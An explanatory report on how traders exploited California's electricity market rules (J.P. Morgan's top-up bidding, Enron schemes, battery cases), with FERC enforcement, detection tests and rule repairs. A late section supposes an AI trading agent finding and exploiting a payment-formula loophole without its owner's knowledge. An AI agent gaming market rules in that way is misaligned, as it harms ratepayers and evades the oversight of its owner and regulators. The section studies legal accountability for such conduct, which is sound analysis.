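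In November 2012 FERC suspended J.P. Morgan's right to sell power at market-based rates for six months, starting in April 2013, under a rule that sellers must give monitors and FERC accurate information. FERC did not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, because a false or misleading answer breaks the rule unless the seller took proper care to prevent it. A monitor's question can therefore be useful even if the answer is evasive.

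### Tests for market power

Besides the screens for exploits described so far, operators and monitors have standard tests for market power, some of which run automatically before the market sets a price. Hildebrandt, who now heads CAISO's monitor, compared the two main kinds of test in *MSA Economics Symposium on Market Monitoring* (2025).

The operators in New England, New York, the Midwest and the central US use a **conduct-and-impact test**. They check whether a bid is too far above the plant's reference level (conduct) and whether it would raise the market price too much (impact). If the bid fails both checks, the operator replaces it with the reference level.

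The limits depend on the location. Where congestion is occasional, the conduct and impact limits are both $100 per MWh. A plant there with a reference level of $40 can bid $130 and pass the conduct test. A bid of $160 fails that test, but it still stands if it raises the market price only from $50 to $90, because a $40 increase passes the impact test. In areas that are often congested, the limits are between $10 and $100. For bids that lead to make-whole payments, the conduct limit is $25.

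Hildebrandt had four criticisms of this approach:

- The operator must decide in advance which areas are often congested, but congestion moves around.
- Sellers can use their market power freely up to the limits.
- Calculating the effect on prices for every real-time interval looks difficult.
- The operator corrects high bids for starting a plant or running it at minimum output only afterwards. By then, a plant that bid too high to be selected has already stayed off.

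Hildebrandt is not neutral, as the head of monitoring at an operator that uses the other method. Still, the second criticism follows directly from having any limit, and the last describes a real way to withhold power.

CAISO uses a **pivotal-supplier test**. A supplier is pivotal if the others could not meet demand. Suppose an area behind a congested line needs 450 MW from local plants, and supplier A has 300 MW, B has 200 MW and C has 100 MW. Removing A would leave 300 MW and removing B would leave 400 MW, so both are pivotal. C is not pivotal, because removing it would leave 500 MW. If the area needs only 250 MW, no single supplier is pivotal, but A and B are pivotal together.

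The residual supply index measures the size of the gap by dividing the capacity left when a supplier is excluded by the amount needed. A supplier is pivotal if its index is below 1. In the first case, A's index is 300 ÷ 450, or about 0.67.

CAISO's software runs the market with the bids as submitted, then checks whether a few suppliers control the power that could relieve the congested lines. If they do, it caps their bids at estimated cost plus 10 percent, with separate estimates for batteries and hydroelectric plants, and runs the market again. According to Hildebrandt, the software lowers very few bids.

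The version of the test that considers three suppliers together may indicate market power where there is little. Hildebrandt also thought the test should ideally subtract electricity that a supplier has already sold at a fixed price, because that supplier gains less from a higher market price. In 2025 CAISO was considering a less strict test, such as one that would cap only pivotal suppliers' bids.

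Neither test was designed to find exploits. A bid of -$30 passes any test for bids that are too high, and J.P. Morgan did not have to be pivotal to collect its top-ups. The conduct test might have flagged the other half of the strategy, though, because J.P. Morgan's price for minimum output was about $45 per MWh above the estimated cost, well beyond a $25 limit.

### Who the monitor reports to

CAISO's market monitor is one of its own departments, while some other operators hire an outside firm. An internal monitor might hesitate to criticize its employer, so federal rules require monitors to report suspected violations by the operator as well as by traders.

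In the year to September 2025, one market monitor reported that a grid operator had switched on plants early and then paid their owners top-ups based on prices the owners submitted later. FERC closed the matter after finding that the operator had acted to keep the grid reliable and that the new prices reflected the plants' costs. By then the operator had begun revising its rules.

A referral is confidential. It has to name the suspect and describe the dates, the conduct, the rule the monitor thinks the suspect broke, and the effect on the market. The monitor needs enough evidence to justify an investigation, which is much less than proof. FERC received 22 referrals that year, opened investigations based on 16, and declined to investigate one. Most of FERC's investigations, whatever their source, end without further action.

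Monitors can still take a long time to notice an exploit, or to persuade others to act. FERC accuses the company American Efficient of improperly selling capacity over 11 years, partly on the basis of old sales data. The National Law Review reports that FERC's investigation began in May 2021, after referrals from the monitors of two markets. A third market had partly barred the company in August 2019.

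### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

FERC has had a surveillance division since 2012, and it can combine data that no single operator's monitor has. In February 2026, FERC staff listed their sources for the western states. They see trades at major hubs such as Palo Verde and get traders' financial positions from the US commodities regulator. They also receive the operators' market data, usually within a week, and the tags for power that crosses between grids.

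The tags can reveal the return leg of a circular schedule. FERC gains access to about 4,800 new tags a day and screens them for loops. It now relies quite heavily on this surveillance. On the day of the presentation, it removed a price cap on western power sales and cited the surveillance programme in its order.

Each month FERC's staff run about 160 electricity screens and dashboards, covering more than 44,000 pricing points. In the 2025 fiscal year, they looked more closely at 1,920 cases and opened inquiries into 36 of them. They sent ten of those inquiries to FERC's investigators, closed 21 and were still working on five when the year ended. Fewer than 2 percent of the cases they reviewed led to an inquiry, so most of the work is finding ordinary explanations for odd results.

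There is little public evidence that monitors use machine learning to find exploits. FERC describes using "algorithmic screens" along with statistical indicators of market power and, since 2025, dashboards whose settings analysts can adjust. It does not mention machine learning in its account of the programme, and neither does Hildebrandt in describing CAISO's monitoring. FERC keeps the details of its screens private, so it may use more advanced methods than it describes.

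FERC's staff say they draw on past manipulation and their own experience when designing screens. Such a screen would probably catch a repeat of Enron's Death Star scheme more readily than an exploit nobody has seen before. FERC's more general searches look more promising for new exploits. Staff check for unusual payments outside the market price and for odd changes in the non-price parts of a bid. A sudden jump in a plant's minimum run time, like the one at J.P. Morgan's Michigan plant, should stand out even if the analyst doesn't know what the owner is trying to do.

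## How did the law decide which exploits were forbidden?

When a market monitor refers a trader to FERC, FERC has to decide whether the trader broke the law. For most of the trades in the Enron memos, the answer was unclear because no rule named them. FERC first relied on a broad clause in California's tariffs. Since 2006 it has also had a national ban on manipulation, which doesn't list the forbidden trades either.

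### The anti-gaming clause

CAISO's tariff addressed gaming in its Market Monitoring and Information Protocol, which mostly described how CAISO's staff should monitor the market. Gaming meant taking unfair advantage of the rules, and it could include taking "undue advantage" of conditions that limited supply, such as outages and low water at hydroelectric dams. The protocol also covered "anomalous market behavior", meaning anything that departed significantly from normal conduct in a competitive market, such as withholding power or making unusual trades.

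In 1997 CAISO had sent the protocol to FERC for information only, but FERC required CAISO to make it part of the tariff. This later mattered because refunds were limited. San Diego Gas and Electric complained about prices in August 2000, and FERC could order refunds of excessive prices only from 2 October, 60 days after the complaint. For earlier sales, including the whole summer's, FERC could take money back only from sellers who had broken a tariff.

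FERC's *Order To Show Cause Concerning Gaming and/or Anomalous Market Behavior* (2003), usually called the Gaming Order, was issued on 25 June 2003. It required more than 40 companies and public agencies to show why their trades between January 2000 and 20 June 2001 were not gaming. FERC sought to recover profits from Ricochet and other trades. It also classed Fat Boy and the utilities' understated demand as gaming, but asked for no money because it saw either no unjust profit or mitigating circumstances. It cleared some other trades as "appropriate arbitrage activity". In a companion order, FERC (2003) pursued Enron and others over gaming through partnerships.

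In the Gaming Order, FERC threatened companies with, at most, repayment of profits and loss of the right to sell power at market-based rates. Enron lost that right the same day, but it was already bankrupt and had little trading left.

Criminal prosecutors could charge Enron's traders with wire fraud without relying on the anti-gaming clause. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception, and the traders had sent CAISO false schedules and offers of reserves they didn't have. Tim Belden, who had run Enron's trading in Portland, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in October 2002. Two other Enron traders also pleaded guilty, Jeffrey Richter in February 2003 and John Forney in August 2004. The charge would be much harder to bring against a trader who had made no false statements to CAISO.

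### Rule 1c.2

FERC first tried a partial list of forbidden practices. Its Market Behavior Rules, in force from December 2003, prohibited four specific practices: wash trades (sales that cancel each other out), trades based on false information, collusion, and creating congestion in order to be paid for relieving it. In August 2005, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which banned any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in wholesale electricity and gas. The Act also raised the maximum fine to $1 million per violation per day.

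FERC put the ban into effect in January 2006 by adopting an electricity rule, Rule 1c.2, modelled on Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* (2006) explains what FERC has to show to prove a violation.

The rule requires a deceptive scheme. A false statement can qualify if it is material, meaning that a reasonable trader would probably have taken it into account. An omission can also qualify if a tariff or a FERC order required the trader to disclose the fact, but traders have no general duty to reveal their strategies. The rule also covers conduct that works as a fraud, which FERC defined broadly as any action "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market".

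The trader must also have acted intentionally or recklessly, and negligence is not enough. Appeals courts describe recklessness differently, and several require something like "conscious disregard" of a risk. FERC doesn't have to prove that the deception fooled anyone or cost anyone money, although it considers losses when it sets a penalty.

Finally, the scheme must be connected to a sale of power or transmission that FERC regulates. The rule applies to "any entity", including city-owned utilities, but a fraud that affects only retail customers falls outside it. A case can fail on this requirement, as in *Hunter v. FERC* (2013), where a federal appeals court threw out a $30 million fine against a gas trader because the trades were in futures, which another agency regulates.

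FERC presumes that an action is lawful if its rules or an approved tariff explicitly provide for it. A trader who followed a grid operator's instructions can also use that as a defence.

Evans argues in *Regulating Electricity-Market Manipulation* that the rule as written covers only fraud. Traders can also manipulate the market without deceiving anyone, so FERC has to stretch the rule's wording to cover them. The definition of fraud supports this criticism. An owner who openly shuts a plant to raise prices impairs the market on purpose, but few people would call that fraud.

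### J.P. Morgan and the $410 million settlement

J.P. Morgan's bids were harder to judge than Enron's schedules because most of them broke no specific rule. FERC's enforcement staff found one clear tariff violation, the false minimum run time at the Michigan plant, but the California bids were within the tariff's price limits.

To show that J.P. Morgan had run a deceptive scheme, the staff argued that conduct can deceive without a false statement, citing a 2008 Supreme Court decision on securities fraud. Make-whole payments are meant for owners who bid in good faith to make money in the market. J.P. Morgan expected its bids to lose money there and submitted them to collect the payments. The bids appeared economic in the software only because its design assumed an ordinary seller.

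The evidence of intent was that the company routinely tested bids until it could predict the result. The staff also concluded that the company knew the operators got nothing in return for the inflated payments. The bids were offers to sell wholesale power, so they were clearly linked to a regulated sale.

In July 2013 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. Of those profits, $124 million went to CAISO's customers and $1 million to customers in the Midwest. The company also dropped its claims for further top-ups. In judging the penalty, the staff considered that senior people were involved, that the conduct lasted more than 350 days and that the company never reported it.

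J.P. Morgan settled without admitting or denying the violations, so no court decided whether a bid within a tariff's limits can be fraud. The company could have invoked FERC's presumption, since the tariff expressly allowed each of its prices. FERC could have replied that the tariff allowed each bid but did not provide for using them together to zero out part of a formula. That reply seems the stronger argument against a company that understood the formula as well as J.P. Morgan did, but it is less helpful to a trader who wants to know in advance which combinations are safe.

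### Did traders have fair notice?

Traders had raised this objection long before the J.P. Morgan case. In 2003 a group of them told FERC that the anti-gaming clause was guidance for CAISO's staff, named no trades and was too vague to enforce. They added that CAISO itself had not treated the clause as a ban. Some evidence supports this, since Reliant said CAISO had helped it schedule artificial demand, a practice FERC later called gaming.

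FERC answered that a complete list is impossible. In 2004 it said that requiring one would let regulators pursue only "last year's misconduct". When it revised the Market Behavior Rules after adopting Rule 1c.2, FERC (2006) added that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", and it repeated those words in the J.P. Morgan order. J.P. Morgan's record supports FERC's claim, because the company kept finding new variants of its exploits after CAISO blocked the old ones. But even if no list can be complete, a vague rule may still be unfair to the first person punished under it.

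The courts have mostly sided with FERC. The leading decision on the California tariff is the Ninth Circuit's *MPS Merchant Services, Inc. v. FERC* (2016), which concerned trading in the summer of 2000. A FERC judge had found 34,020 transactions that violated the tariff, more than 20,000 of which affected the market price. The appeals court held that the tariff's text gave sellers notice that Ricochet, Fat Boy and certain kinds of bidding were forbidden. It found no unfair surprise because energy traders were sophisticated.

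One seller, Illinova, had a good argument that the tariff allowed its schedules. The tariff treated a schedule as balanced if supply and demand were within 20 MW of each other, and Illinova said it had never overstated demand by more than that. FERC replied that the tolerance only determined whether CAISO would accept a schedule, and did not permit sellers to submit false ones. The court described FERC's reading as "not incontrovertible" but upheld it as reasonable. A seller could therefore lose even if it had stayed within a numerical limit in the tariff.

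FERC had also changed its position on Fat Boy. It had earlier described the trade as often good for the grid but later found that it threatened reliability, and the court accepted the later finding. By 2016 FERC was ordering the remaining sellers to repay overcharges for every hour in which any of them had inflated the price. The court did not review that order, which was not yet final.

A court might decide *MPS* differently today, because the original decision deferred to FERC under a test based on the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The decision also concerned the old tariff, so it did not settle whether Rule 1c.2 gives fair notice. The fair-notice objection is weaker under that rule because FERC has to prove intent, and a trader who set out to deceive the market has less reason to claim they lacked notice.

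Few cases under Rule 1c.2 get far in court. In *FERC v. City Power Marketing* (2016), a federal judge refused to dismiss a case against a firm accused of making trades that cancelled out, just to collect a payment. The firm later settled. American Efficient, which FERC accused of improperly selling capacity, contested the accusation. In April 2026 FERC rejected its defences and ordered it and its affiliates to pay $1.1 billion, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026).

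### The battery cases

California's recent cases involve batteries, which can sell regulation down by charging when CAISO signals them to. They have to buy the power they charge with, so providing this service is expensive when power prices are high.

Terra-Gen, a renewable energy company, sold this service a day ahead from a 65 MW battery system in Kern County. When real-time prices were high, it claimed that the batteries were out of service or took them off CAISO's automatic control. It never did this when CAISO wanted the batteries to sell power, Utility Dive reported. After paying charges for not following the signals, the company still made $681,007 over 262 hours between July 2020 and April 2022.

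FERC had unusually direct evidence of intent. McGuireWoods' *FERC Settlements Reflect Enforcement Focus on Generators’ Failure to Provide Value* quotes an email in which a vice-president wrote that if CAISO asked the battery to charge at a high price, "we will leave the market". After CAISO's monitor began asking questions, the same executive told colleagues, "we did violate the tariff". At the time, a 2021 settlement over a wind farm required Terra-Gen to report known violations, but the company left this one out of its next report.

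In April 2026 Terra-Gen agreed to pay a $4.95 million penalty and return the $681,007 with interest. It admitted breaking the tariff and its duty of candour, but neither admitted nor denied manipulation. CAISO's *Allocation of Disgorged Funds from FERC Order Doc. IN26-2-000* (2026) explains that the returned money will go to the companies that schedule power, in proportion to the demand they served during those months.

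REV Renewables gave CAISO false forecasts of how much charge its 40 MW Vista battery would hold at the start of the day. The battery could win a regulation-down award for the early morning only if that forecast was 4 MWh or less. REV submitted such a forecast on 33 consecutive days, although the battery's commitments for the previous evening meant it would hold about 20 MWh. CAISO's system then tried to charge the battery to provide regulation down and discharge it to make room for that energy. Under the rules at the time, CAISO paid REV $1.45 million for the charging, plus $185,000 for the awards.

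According to Energy-Storage.news' *REV Renewables, NextEra settle with US regulator*, FERC's staff concluded that REV "knew, or should have known" its forecasts were wrong. "Should have known" describes carelessness, which would not be enough to prove manipulation under Rule 1c.2. The staff could use that lower standard because they relied on specific CAISO rules about accurate information. REV settled in August 2024 without admitting or denying the violations.

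Several NextEra sites had solar panels and batteries sharing a grid connection too small for both at full output. NextEra had programmed software controllers to cut back the batteries when the connection was full, so that the solar panels could keep selling. This was allowed until December 2021, when CAISO prohibited batteries at such sites from departing from its instructions while they were providing reserves. NextEra said it was unaware of the change, and its controllers kept operating as before, breaking the new rule in 3,835 five-minute intervals before September 2023.

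The table also includes MPH Rockaway, which owns a New York gas plant and admitted that it failed to report a 2.7 MW loss of output.

| Company | Repaid | Penalty | Penalty per dollar repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra-Gen | $681,007 | $4,950,000 | $7.27 |
| J.P. Morgan | $125 million | $285 million | $2.28 |
| REV Renewables | $1.67 million | $1 million | $0.60 |
| MPH Rockaway | $626,642 | $185,000 | $0.30 |
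| NextEra | $381,724 | $105,000 | $0.28 |

The two companies that FERC's staff accused of deliberate manipulation paid more in penalties than they gave back, and the other three paid less. Intent probably explains much of the difference, but Terra-Gen had also settled an earlier case and misled FERC about this one.

### Who has intent when an AI agent finds the exploit?

FERC's evidence of intent usually comes from documents people wrote, such as Terra-Gen's emails and J.P. Morgan's presentations. Without such documents, it can try to infer intent from the trades, as it did with GreenHat Energy, a firm founded by John Bartholomew and Andrew Kittell, two of the traders behind J.P. Morgan's bids. GreenHat built up a large position in congestion contracts in PJM, an eastern US market, then defaulted and left others to cover the losses. Mondaq's *FERC Imposes Substantial Penalties and Disgorgement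 in GreenHat Case* notes that FERC relied on circumstantial evidence and that one commissioner dissented forcefully.

With an AI agent, the inference from trades to purpose is weaker, because trial and error could produce the same bids.

Legal scholars have studied this problem mainly for financial markets. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Gina-Gail Fletcher argues that the law ties liability to an intent that algorithms can't legally form, and that it is nearly impossible to work out what the person behind the algorithm intended except in the most egregious cases. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee proposes a sliding scale, under which courts would apply the usual test of intent where people supervise a system or can understand its decisions, and a looser test where the system runs autonomously or nobody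 can explain its decisions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people and companies that use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that nobody has to establish what the AI itself intended.

We can use the J.P. Morgan case to test how much of a problem this is under Rule 1c.2. Suppose a plant owner's AI agent discovers Strategy A, the combination of bids that exploited the top-up formula.

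- If the owner told the agent to look for ways to increase top-ups, the owner's intent is fairly clear.
- If the owner saw that the top-ups were several times the plant's market losses and let the agent continue, FERC could argue recklessness. J.P. Morgan's executives saw figures like that in January 2011.
- If the owner told the agent to maximize profit and never checked where the profit came from, the owner may only have been negligent, and the rule doesn't cover negligence.

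If the owner really didn't know what its agent was doing, FERC might have nothing to charge. Strategy A broke no specific tariff rule, and FERC's definition of fraud depends on purpose, so without a purpose it is hard to show even that a scheme was deceptive. Once the market monitor asked about the scheme, the owner could no longer claim not to know. But J.P. Morgan had used Strategy A for about six months before CAISO's monitor asked about it, and an owner who really didn't know might be able to keep the profits from such a period.

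Tariff rules can apply to conduct without intent, as they did with NextEra's controllers. The Ninth Circuit went further in *MPS*, which involved APX, a company that passed its customers' schedules on to CAISO. APX argued that it wasn't responsible for false schedules it didn't know about. The court upheld FERC's view that intent is irrelevant to a tariff violation, and that APX shared liability wherever FERC couldn't trace the violation to a particular customer. A company that submits bids for other people's AI agents could face a similar claim.

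California's old anti-gaming clause would therefore suit AI agents better than Rule 1c.2 in one respect, because it covered unfair advantage whether or not anyone had planned it. But it would also bring back the fair-notice problem in its worst form, because its standard was vague and required no proof of intent. Applying such a clause would be easier to defend if regulators sought only the return of profits, as FERC did in 2003, rather than a large fine.

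The European Union requires more of companies before anything goes wrong. In 2024, Regulation 2024/1106 revised REMIT, the EU's 2011 regulation on wholesale energy markets, and added duties for firms that trade energy by algorithm. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent bidding on behalf of a power plant would probably meet this definition.

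Firms that trade by algorithm must set trading limits, test and monitor their systems, and have controls that prevent those systems from breaking REMIT or disrupting the market. They must also notify their national regulator and the EU's energy agency that they trade this way. The regulator can ask for a description of their strategies, limits and tests. REMIT's definition of manipulation depends less on intent than the American rule does. An order that gives a misleading signal about supply, demand or price can count as manipulation whatever the trader meant, though a charge of attempted manipulation requires intent.

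An owner could breach these duties just by never checking what an agent was doing. The duties may do less to prevent an exploit like Strategy A. J.P. Morgan's bids stayed within the price limits and caused no obvious disruption, so a firm could test for limit violations and disruption and find nothing wrong. If a firm describes an agent's strategy to the regulator and the agent keeps learning, the description may soon be out of date.

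## How were the rules repaired, and what did each repair open up?

Making a trader return money leaves the faulty rule in place. Since 2000 CAISO has repaired its rules in several ways, from a notice to traders that took one day to a redesign that took about seven years. Most repairs stopped the trade that prompted them, but several gave traders something new to exploit.

### A quick ban and a fix that CAISO dropped

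CAISO's fastest repair was its July 2000 ban on collecting congestion payments for non-firm exports and then cancelling the exports. The ban came the day after Enron last profited from the exploit. CAISO issued it under the protocol that contained the anti-gaming clause, so it didn't have to change the tariff first.

CAISO found no further cases of the banned trade. But the ban didn't cover firm exports or "wheel-throughs", which are schedules that import power at one border and export it at another. In October 2002 CAISO was still considering a rule to take back congestion payments when the power didn't flow.

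CAISO was also preparing a broader repair for Get Shorty. Suppliers could still buy back reserves they had sold a day ahead, but they would pay the higher of the day-ahead and hour-ahead prices. A trader who had sold at $60 would pay at least $60 and gain nothing. CAISO wouldn't need to find out whether the trader ever had a plant. But companies with a real plant on standby would lose the profit too, although their buybacks did little harm.

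CAISO had known about some flaws for years. In 1999 it proposed changing its software to reject every schedule on a line that was out of service, but it dropped the idea after the California Power Exchange objected that the change would conflict with the Exchange's own software. From 2000 to mid-2002, firms collected about $4.7 million for schedules on out-of-service lines. The Exchange closed in January 2001, which removed the objection, but 21 months later CAISO was still considering whether to ask FERC for the change.

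### Price caps and Ricochet

The hard price cap of 2000 didn't cover CAISO's emergency purchases, which encouraged Ricochet. On 8 December 2000, a "soft" cap replaced the hard one. Sellers could charge more than $250 per MWh (later $150), but they had to report their costs and might have to pay refunds. This gave traders a different reason to use Ricochet. CAISO could trace power from a California plant to that plant's costs, but imports weren't tied to any plant. CAISO believed suppliers sent power out and back to disguise where it came from and what it cost to produce.

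In January 2001 many sellers stopped selling to CAISO directly, and the state began buying power through its own agency. Sellers who exported power and sold it to the agency could expect prompt payment and did not have to report their costs. FERC left those sales out of its refund order that July, so as of 2002 the sellers had avoided refunds.

CAISO concluded that a cap for California alone would always encourage exports, and that price limits had to cover the whole region. It also wanted utilities to arrange capacity in advance, so that less supply depended on last-minute purchases. California now requires this. According to Hildebrandt, companies that serve customers must secure enough capacity for their forecast monthly peak plus 17 percent, and the plants paid to provide that capacity must offer their power to the market.

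### Emergency changes to the top-up formula

FERC normally requires 60 days' notice before a tariff changes, which would have given J.P. Morgan two more months of inflated top-ups. FERC counted four emergency filings in 2011 and 2012 in which CAISO or MISO asked it to waive the notice period because of the company's bidding, and it granted all four requests.

CAISO made the first of these filings on 21 March 2011 and corrected it four days later. The new formula applied from 26 March, but FERC didn't approve it until 4 May, in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011). For more than five weeks, owners had to bid without being sure which formula would determine their pay.

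The new formula counted all of a plant's day-ahead revenue when the plant produced less than it had sold. This removed most of the profit from Strategy A, but CAISO had repaired only half of the calculation. The adjustment factor still removed a plant's -$30 bids from its costs, and J.P. Morgan used this flaw in its midnight strategy a few weeks later.

CAISO filed a second repair on 22 June, and it took effect the next day. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011) describes three changes:

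- Negative bids now counted in full, even if the plant didn't deliver the energy.
- CAISO stopped covering losses from ramping at the start of a day or around a self-scheduled hour.
- When CAISO had to order a plant to run so that it could use reserves it had already bought, it could pay the market price or the plant's estimated cost, whichever was higher, instead of the plant's bid.

CAISO tested the ramping rule on payments from 2010, before anyone had used the midnight strategy. Only nine units would have lost money, $88,000 in total, so the rule would have cost honest owners very little.

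The third change was more controversial. NRG, which owned several California plants, argued that a plant could end up with unusable reserves even if its owner wasn't trying to game the market. CAISO replied that new software would soon stop it from buying more reserves than a plant could deliver at its scheduled output. But the software wouldn't help with the extra capacity that CAISO reserved after the day-ahead auction, and it couldn't stop an owner from buying back energy in real time and leaving the plant at its minimum output.

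CAISO's operators had already tried to work around the problem by buying extra reserves an hour ahead. They could use these reserves only after something went wrong, such as a plant failure, and CAISO said the workaround had made the grid less reliable.

CAISO normally consults market participants before it changes a rule. It made both of these changes first and promised to consult afterwards. Consulting first would have warned J.P. Morgan, but it might also have revealed that the March repair was incomplete.

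The limit on bids for minimum output has also fallen, from 200 percent of estimated cost when J.P. Morgan was bidding to 125 percent today. For a unit like Huntington Beach 3, with a cost of about $45 per MWh, that would lower the highest allowed bid from $90 to about $56. Hildebrandt reports that most gas plants not owned or controlled by utilities bid at the limit.

### Recalculating past payments

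CAISO also tried to correct payments it had already made. Its *Technical Bulletin 2011-04-01* (2011) explained how CAISO would recalculate top-ups going back to August 2010. FERC replied in May that CAISO had to ask permission first and state the amounts.

FERC gave its permission in June 2013. Troutman Energy Report put the total at about $52 million. CAISO had already finished the part for August 2010 to March 2011, which came to $35.3 million, and expected another $16.7 million for the period from the market's opening in April 2009 to July 2010. J.P. Morgan hadn't started Strategy A by the end of that earlier period, so the formula seems to have been overpaying plants by about $1 million a month even without deliberate exploitation.

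J.P. Morgan argued that the original formula was consistent with the tariff, so there was nothing to correct. FERC disagreed. The formula had been in a manual that CAISO wrote itself, and FERC held that recalculating the payments put the tariff into effect as filed.

This reasoning also limited how much CAISO could recover. The old tariff required CAISO to count revenue from energy that a plant had delivered, including its minimum output, but not revenue from energy that the plant had sold but never produced. That is probably why the $35.3 million is well below the $57 million in overpayments that CAISO had linked to J.P. Morgan's kind of bidding over nearly the same months.

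The March 2011 repair moved the formula from the manual into the tariff, where FERC said it belonged. Traders now get formal notice of changes. But CAISO would probably find it much harder to undo a mistake in the tariff, because it could no longer argue that it had misapplied the rules.

### Locational prices and a joint auction

CAISO was already planning the 2009 redesign when it analysed the Enron trades in 2002. FERC conditionally accepted the top-up mechanism as part of the new design in September 2006, two and a half years before the new market opened.

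The new market sets a separate price at each point on the grid, equal to the cost of supplying one more MWh there. Suppose one more MWh costs $20 to produce in the north and $50 in the south, and the line carrying power south is full. The price is then $20 in the north and $50 in the south. Sellers receive the price at their location, and buyers pay the price at theirs. CAISO's software calculates the prices from a model of individual lines, so it no longer assumes that power follows the route a trader wrote down.

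CAISO also began buying energy and reserves in one day-ahead auction. If energy sells for $50 per MWh and a plant's costs are $30, the plant gives up $20 on every MWh it holds in reserve. The software accounts for this lost profit when it selects which plants produce and which stand by. According to Hildebrandt's figures, reserve costs fell after the change and now average about 1 percent of energy costs.

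The redesign affected the older exploits in different ways:

| Old exploit | What changed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Get Shorty | Traders could no longer buy back reserves | Selling reserves that a plant couldn't deliver, as J.P. Morgan did |
| Fat Boy | Sellers no longer had to invent matching demand | Trading on the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices |
| Cancelled exports | A trader who cancelled had to settle at a later price | Cancelling when the later price was favourable |
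| Load Shift | Prices reflected individual lines instead of large zones | Raising the value of congestion contracts by other means, as FERC's staff accused ETRACOM of doing |
| Death Star | CAISO modelled power flows more realistically | Hiding the return leg on lines outside CAISO's system |

CAISO later added a rule for cancelled border trades. If a trader sells an import a day ahead and buys it back an hour ahead, CAISO takes back any profit unless the trader had reserved transmission and filed a tag for the power. Brookfield, an energy trading company, complained that the rule forced honest importers to pay for transmission they might not need.

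Locational pricing also helps explain why J.P. Morgan found so much to exploit in top-ups. The price at each location reflects only a plant's bid for additional energy, not the cost of starting the plant and running it at minimum output. An operator that wants plants to bid their true costs has to cover those costs separately, and CAISO used a formula to set the payments.

### Convergence bidding

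In 2002 CAISO was already discussing a legal version of Fat Boy, in which traders would label their invented demand as "virtual". Operators could then ignore it when deciding how many plants they needed.

CAISO introduced convergence bidding in February 2011. A trader buys or sells power a day ahead with no intention of using or producing it, then takes the opposite position in real time (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Majority of CAISO's Conceptual Filing on Convergence Bidding*, 2010). Like other arbitrage, this should narrow the gap between day-ahead and real-time prices, and FERC hoped it would give utilities less reason to understate their demand.

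Problems arose at California's borders because CAISO had two real-time prices. Imports and exports settled at a price set an hour ahead, while power inside the state settled at a price that changed every five minutes. The hour-ahead price was usually lower.

A trader could therefore sell 100 MW of virtual power at the border and buy 100 MW inside the state. In the day-ahead market the two trades cancelled out. The trader then bought at the hour-ahead price and sold at the five-minute price:

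profit = Q × (five-minute price − hour-ahead price)

With prices of $38 and $30, that comes to $800 an hour on 100 MW. CAISO's outside economists, Bushnell, Harvey and colleagues (2011), explained in *Final Opinion on Intertie Convergence Bidding and the Imbalance Energy Offset* why the trades did nothing to close the price gap. When there was no congestion, the trades had no effect on day-ahead prices because they balanced. They also had no effect on the later prices, because CAISO removed virtual bids before calculating those. Traders could therefore repeat the trade without reducing their own profit, and companies that served customers or exported power paid for it through a special charge.

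CAISO (2011) told FERC that this charge had more than doubled since convergence bidding began, and the border trades were still costing over $3 million a month in October. According to FERC, traders replied that the trades accounted for "only" $34.9 million of the $53 million total, but that is about two-thirds.

In September 2011, CAISO asked FERC to end convergence (virtual) bidding at the borders, and FERC suspended it there from 28 November. FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Proposed Tariff Revisions* (2013) records the argument that followed. Several traders said importers needed virtual bids to protect themselves against price changes, especially importers of wind or solar power. Gila River, a power producer, said it would probably import less without them. CAISO's monitor checked ten months of bids and found no evidence that anyone had used them to protect deliveries of renewable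 power. CAISO also reported that prices had moved closer together since the suspension.

Bushnell and colleagues supported the suspension but thought it treated a symptom. The special charge had existed before convergence bidding, because CAISO was buying and selling the same power at two prices. They considered three deeper repairs, and each had a drawback:

- A full hour-ahead market, in which utilities could also bid, would take years to build.
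- Paying importers the five-minute price would leave them at risk of selling below their own offers.
- Guaranteeing importers their offers, as New York's operator did, would remove that risk but create another top-up.

FERC later let CAISO delete convergence bidding at the borders from its tariff, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Eliminates Intertie Convergence Bids in CAISO*. Convergence bidding continued inside the state.

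CAISO has also suspended all convergence bidding once, on 16 August 2020, during a severe heat wave. It said the bids were "detrimentally" affecting the grid, according to Bloomberg's *The Blackout Trade*. Virtual sales can cause trouble in a shortage because no power plant backs them. If the day-ahead software accepts a virtual offer in place of a real one, fewer plants may be ready the next day. CAISO then has to find replacements in a second step, and in a heat wave none may be left.

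CAISO had prepared for something like this by including in its original proposal the power to suspend a single firm, a single location or the entire system (FERC, 2011). The suspension was temporary, and by 2025 Hildebrandt listed virtual supply among the offers that often set the market price.

### Separate top-ups and very low bids

In 2011 CAISO decided whether to pay a plant a top-up by adding up its costs and revenues from all its markets over a day. Calpine, a large owner of gas plants, asked CAISO, with good reason, to treat the day-ahead and real-time markets separately. When the two are combined, a real-time loss may come out of the profit a plant has already earned in the day-ahead market, so the owner has less reason to offer flexibility in real time.

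CAISO now calculates the two top-ups separately, and Hildebrandt considers this a source of gaming. Suppose a plant bids $10,000 for its minimum output, earns $7,000 in the day-ahead market, and then makes a $4,000 profit on extra sales in real time. Over the whole day it has covered its bid with $1,000 to spare, but because the calculations are separate, it still receives a $3,000 top-up and keeps the $4,000.

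Hildebrandt also describes the "dec game", which he traces back to 1998. An owner sells power a day ahead from a plant whose output CAISO is likely to cut in real time, perhaps because a transmission line is full. The owner then submits a very low bid to buy the energy back. If the market price is $10 per MWh and the bid is -$150, the lowest allowed, CAISO may owe the owner $160 for every MWh the plant doesn't produce.

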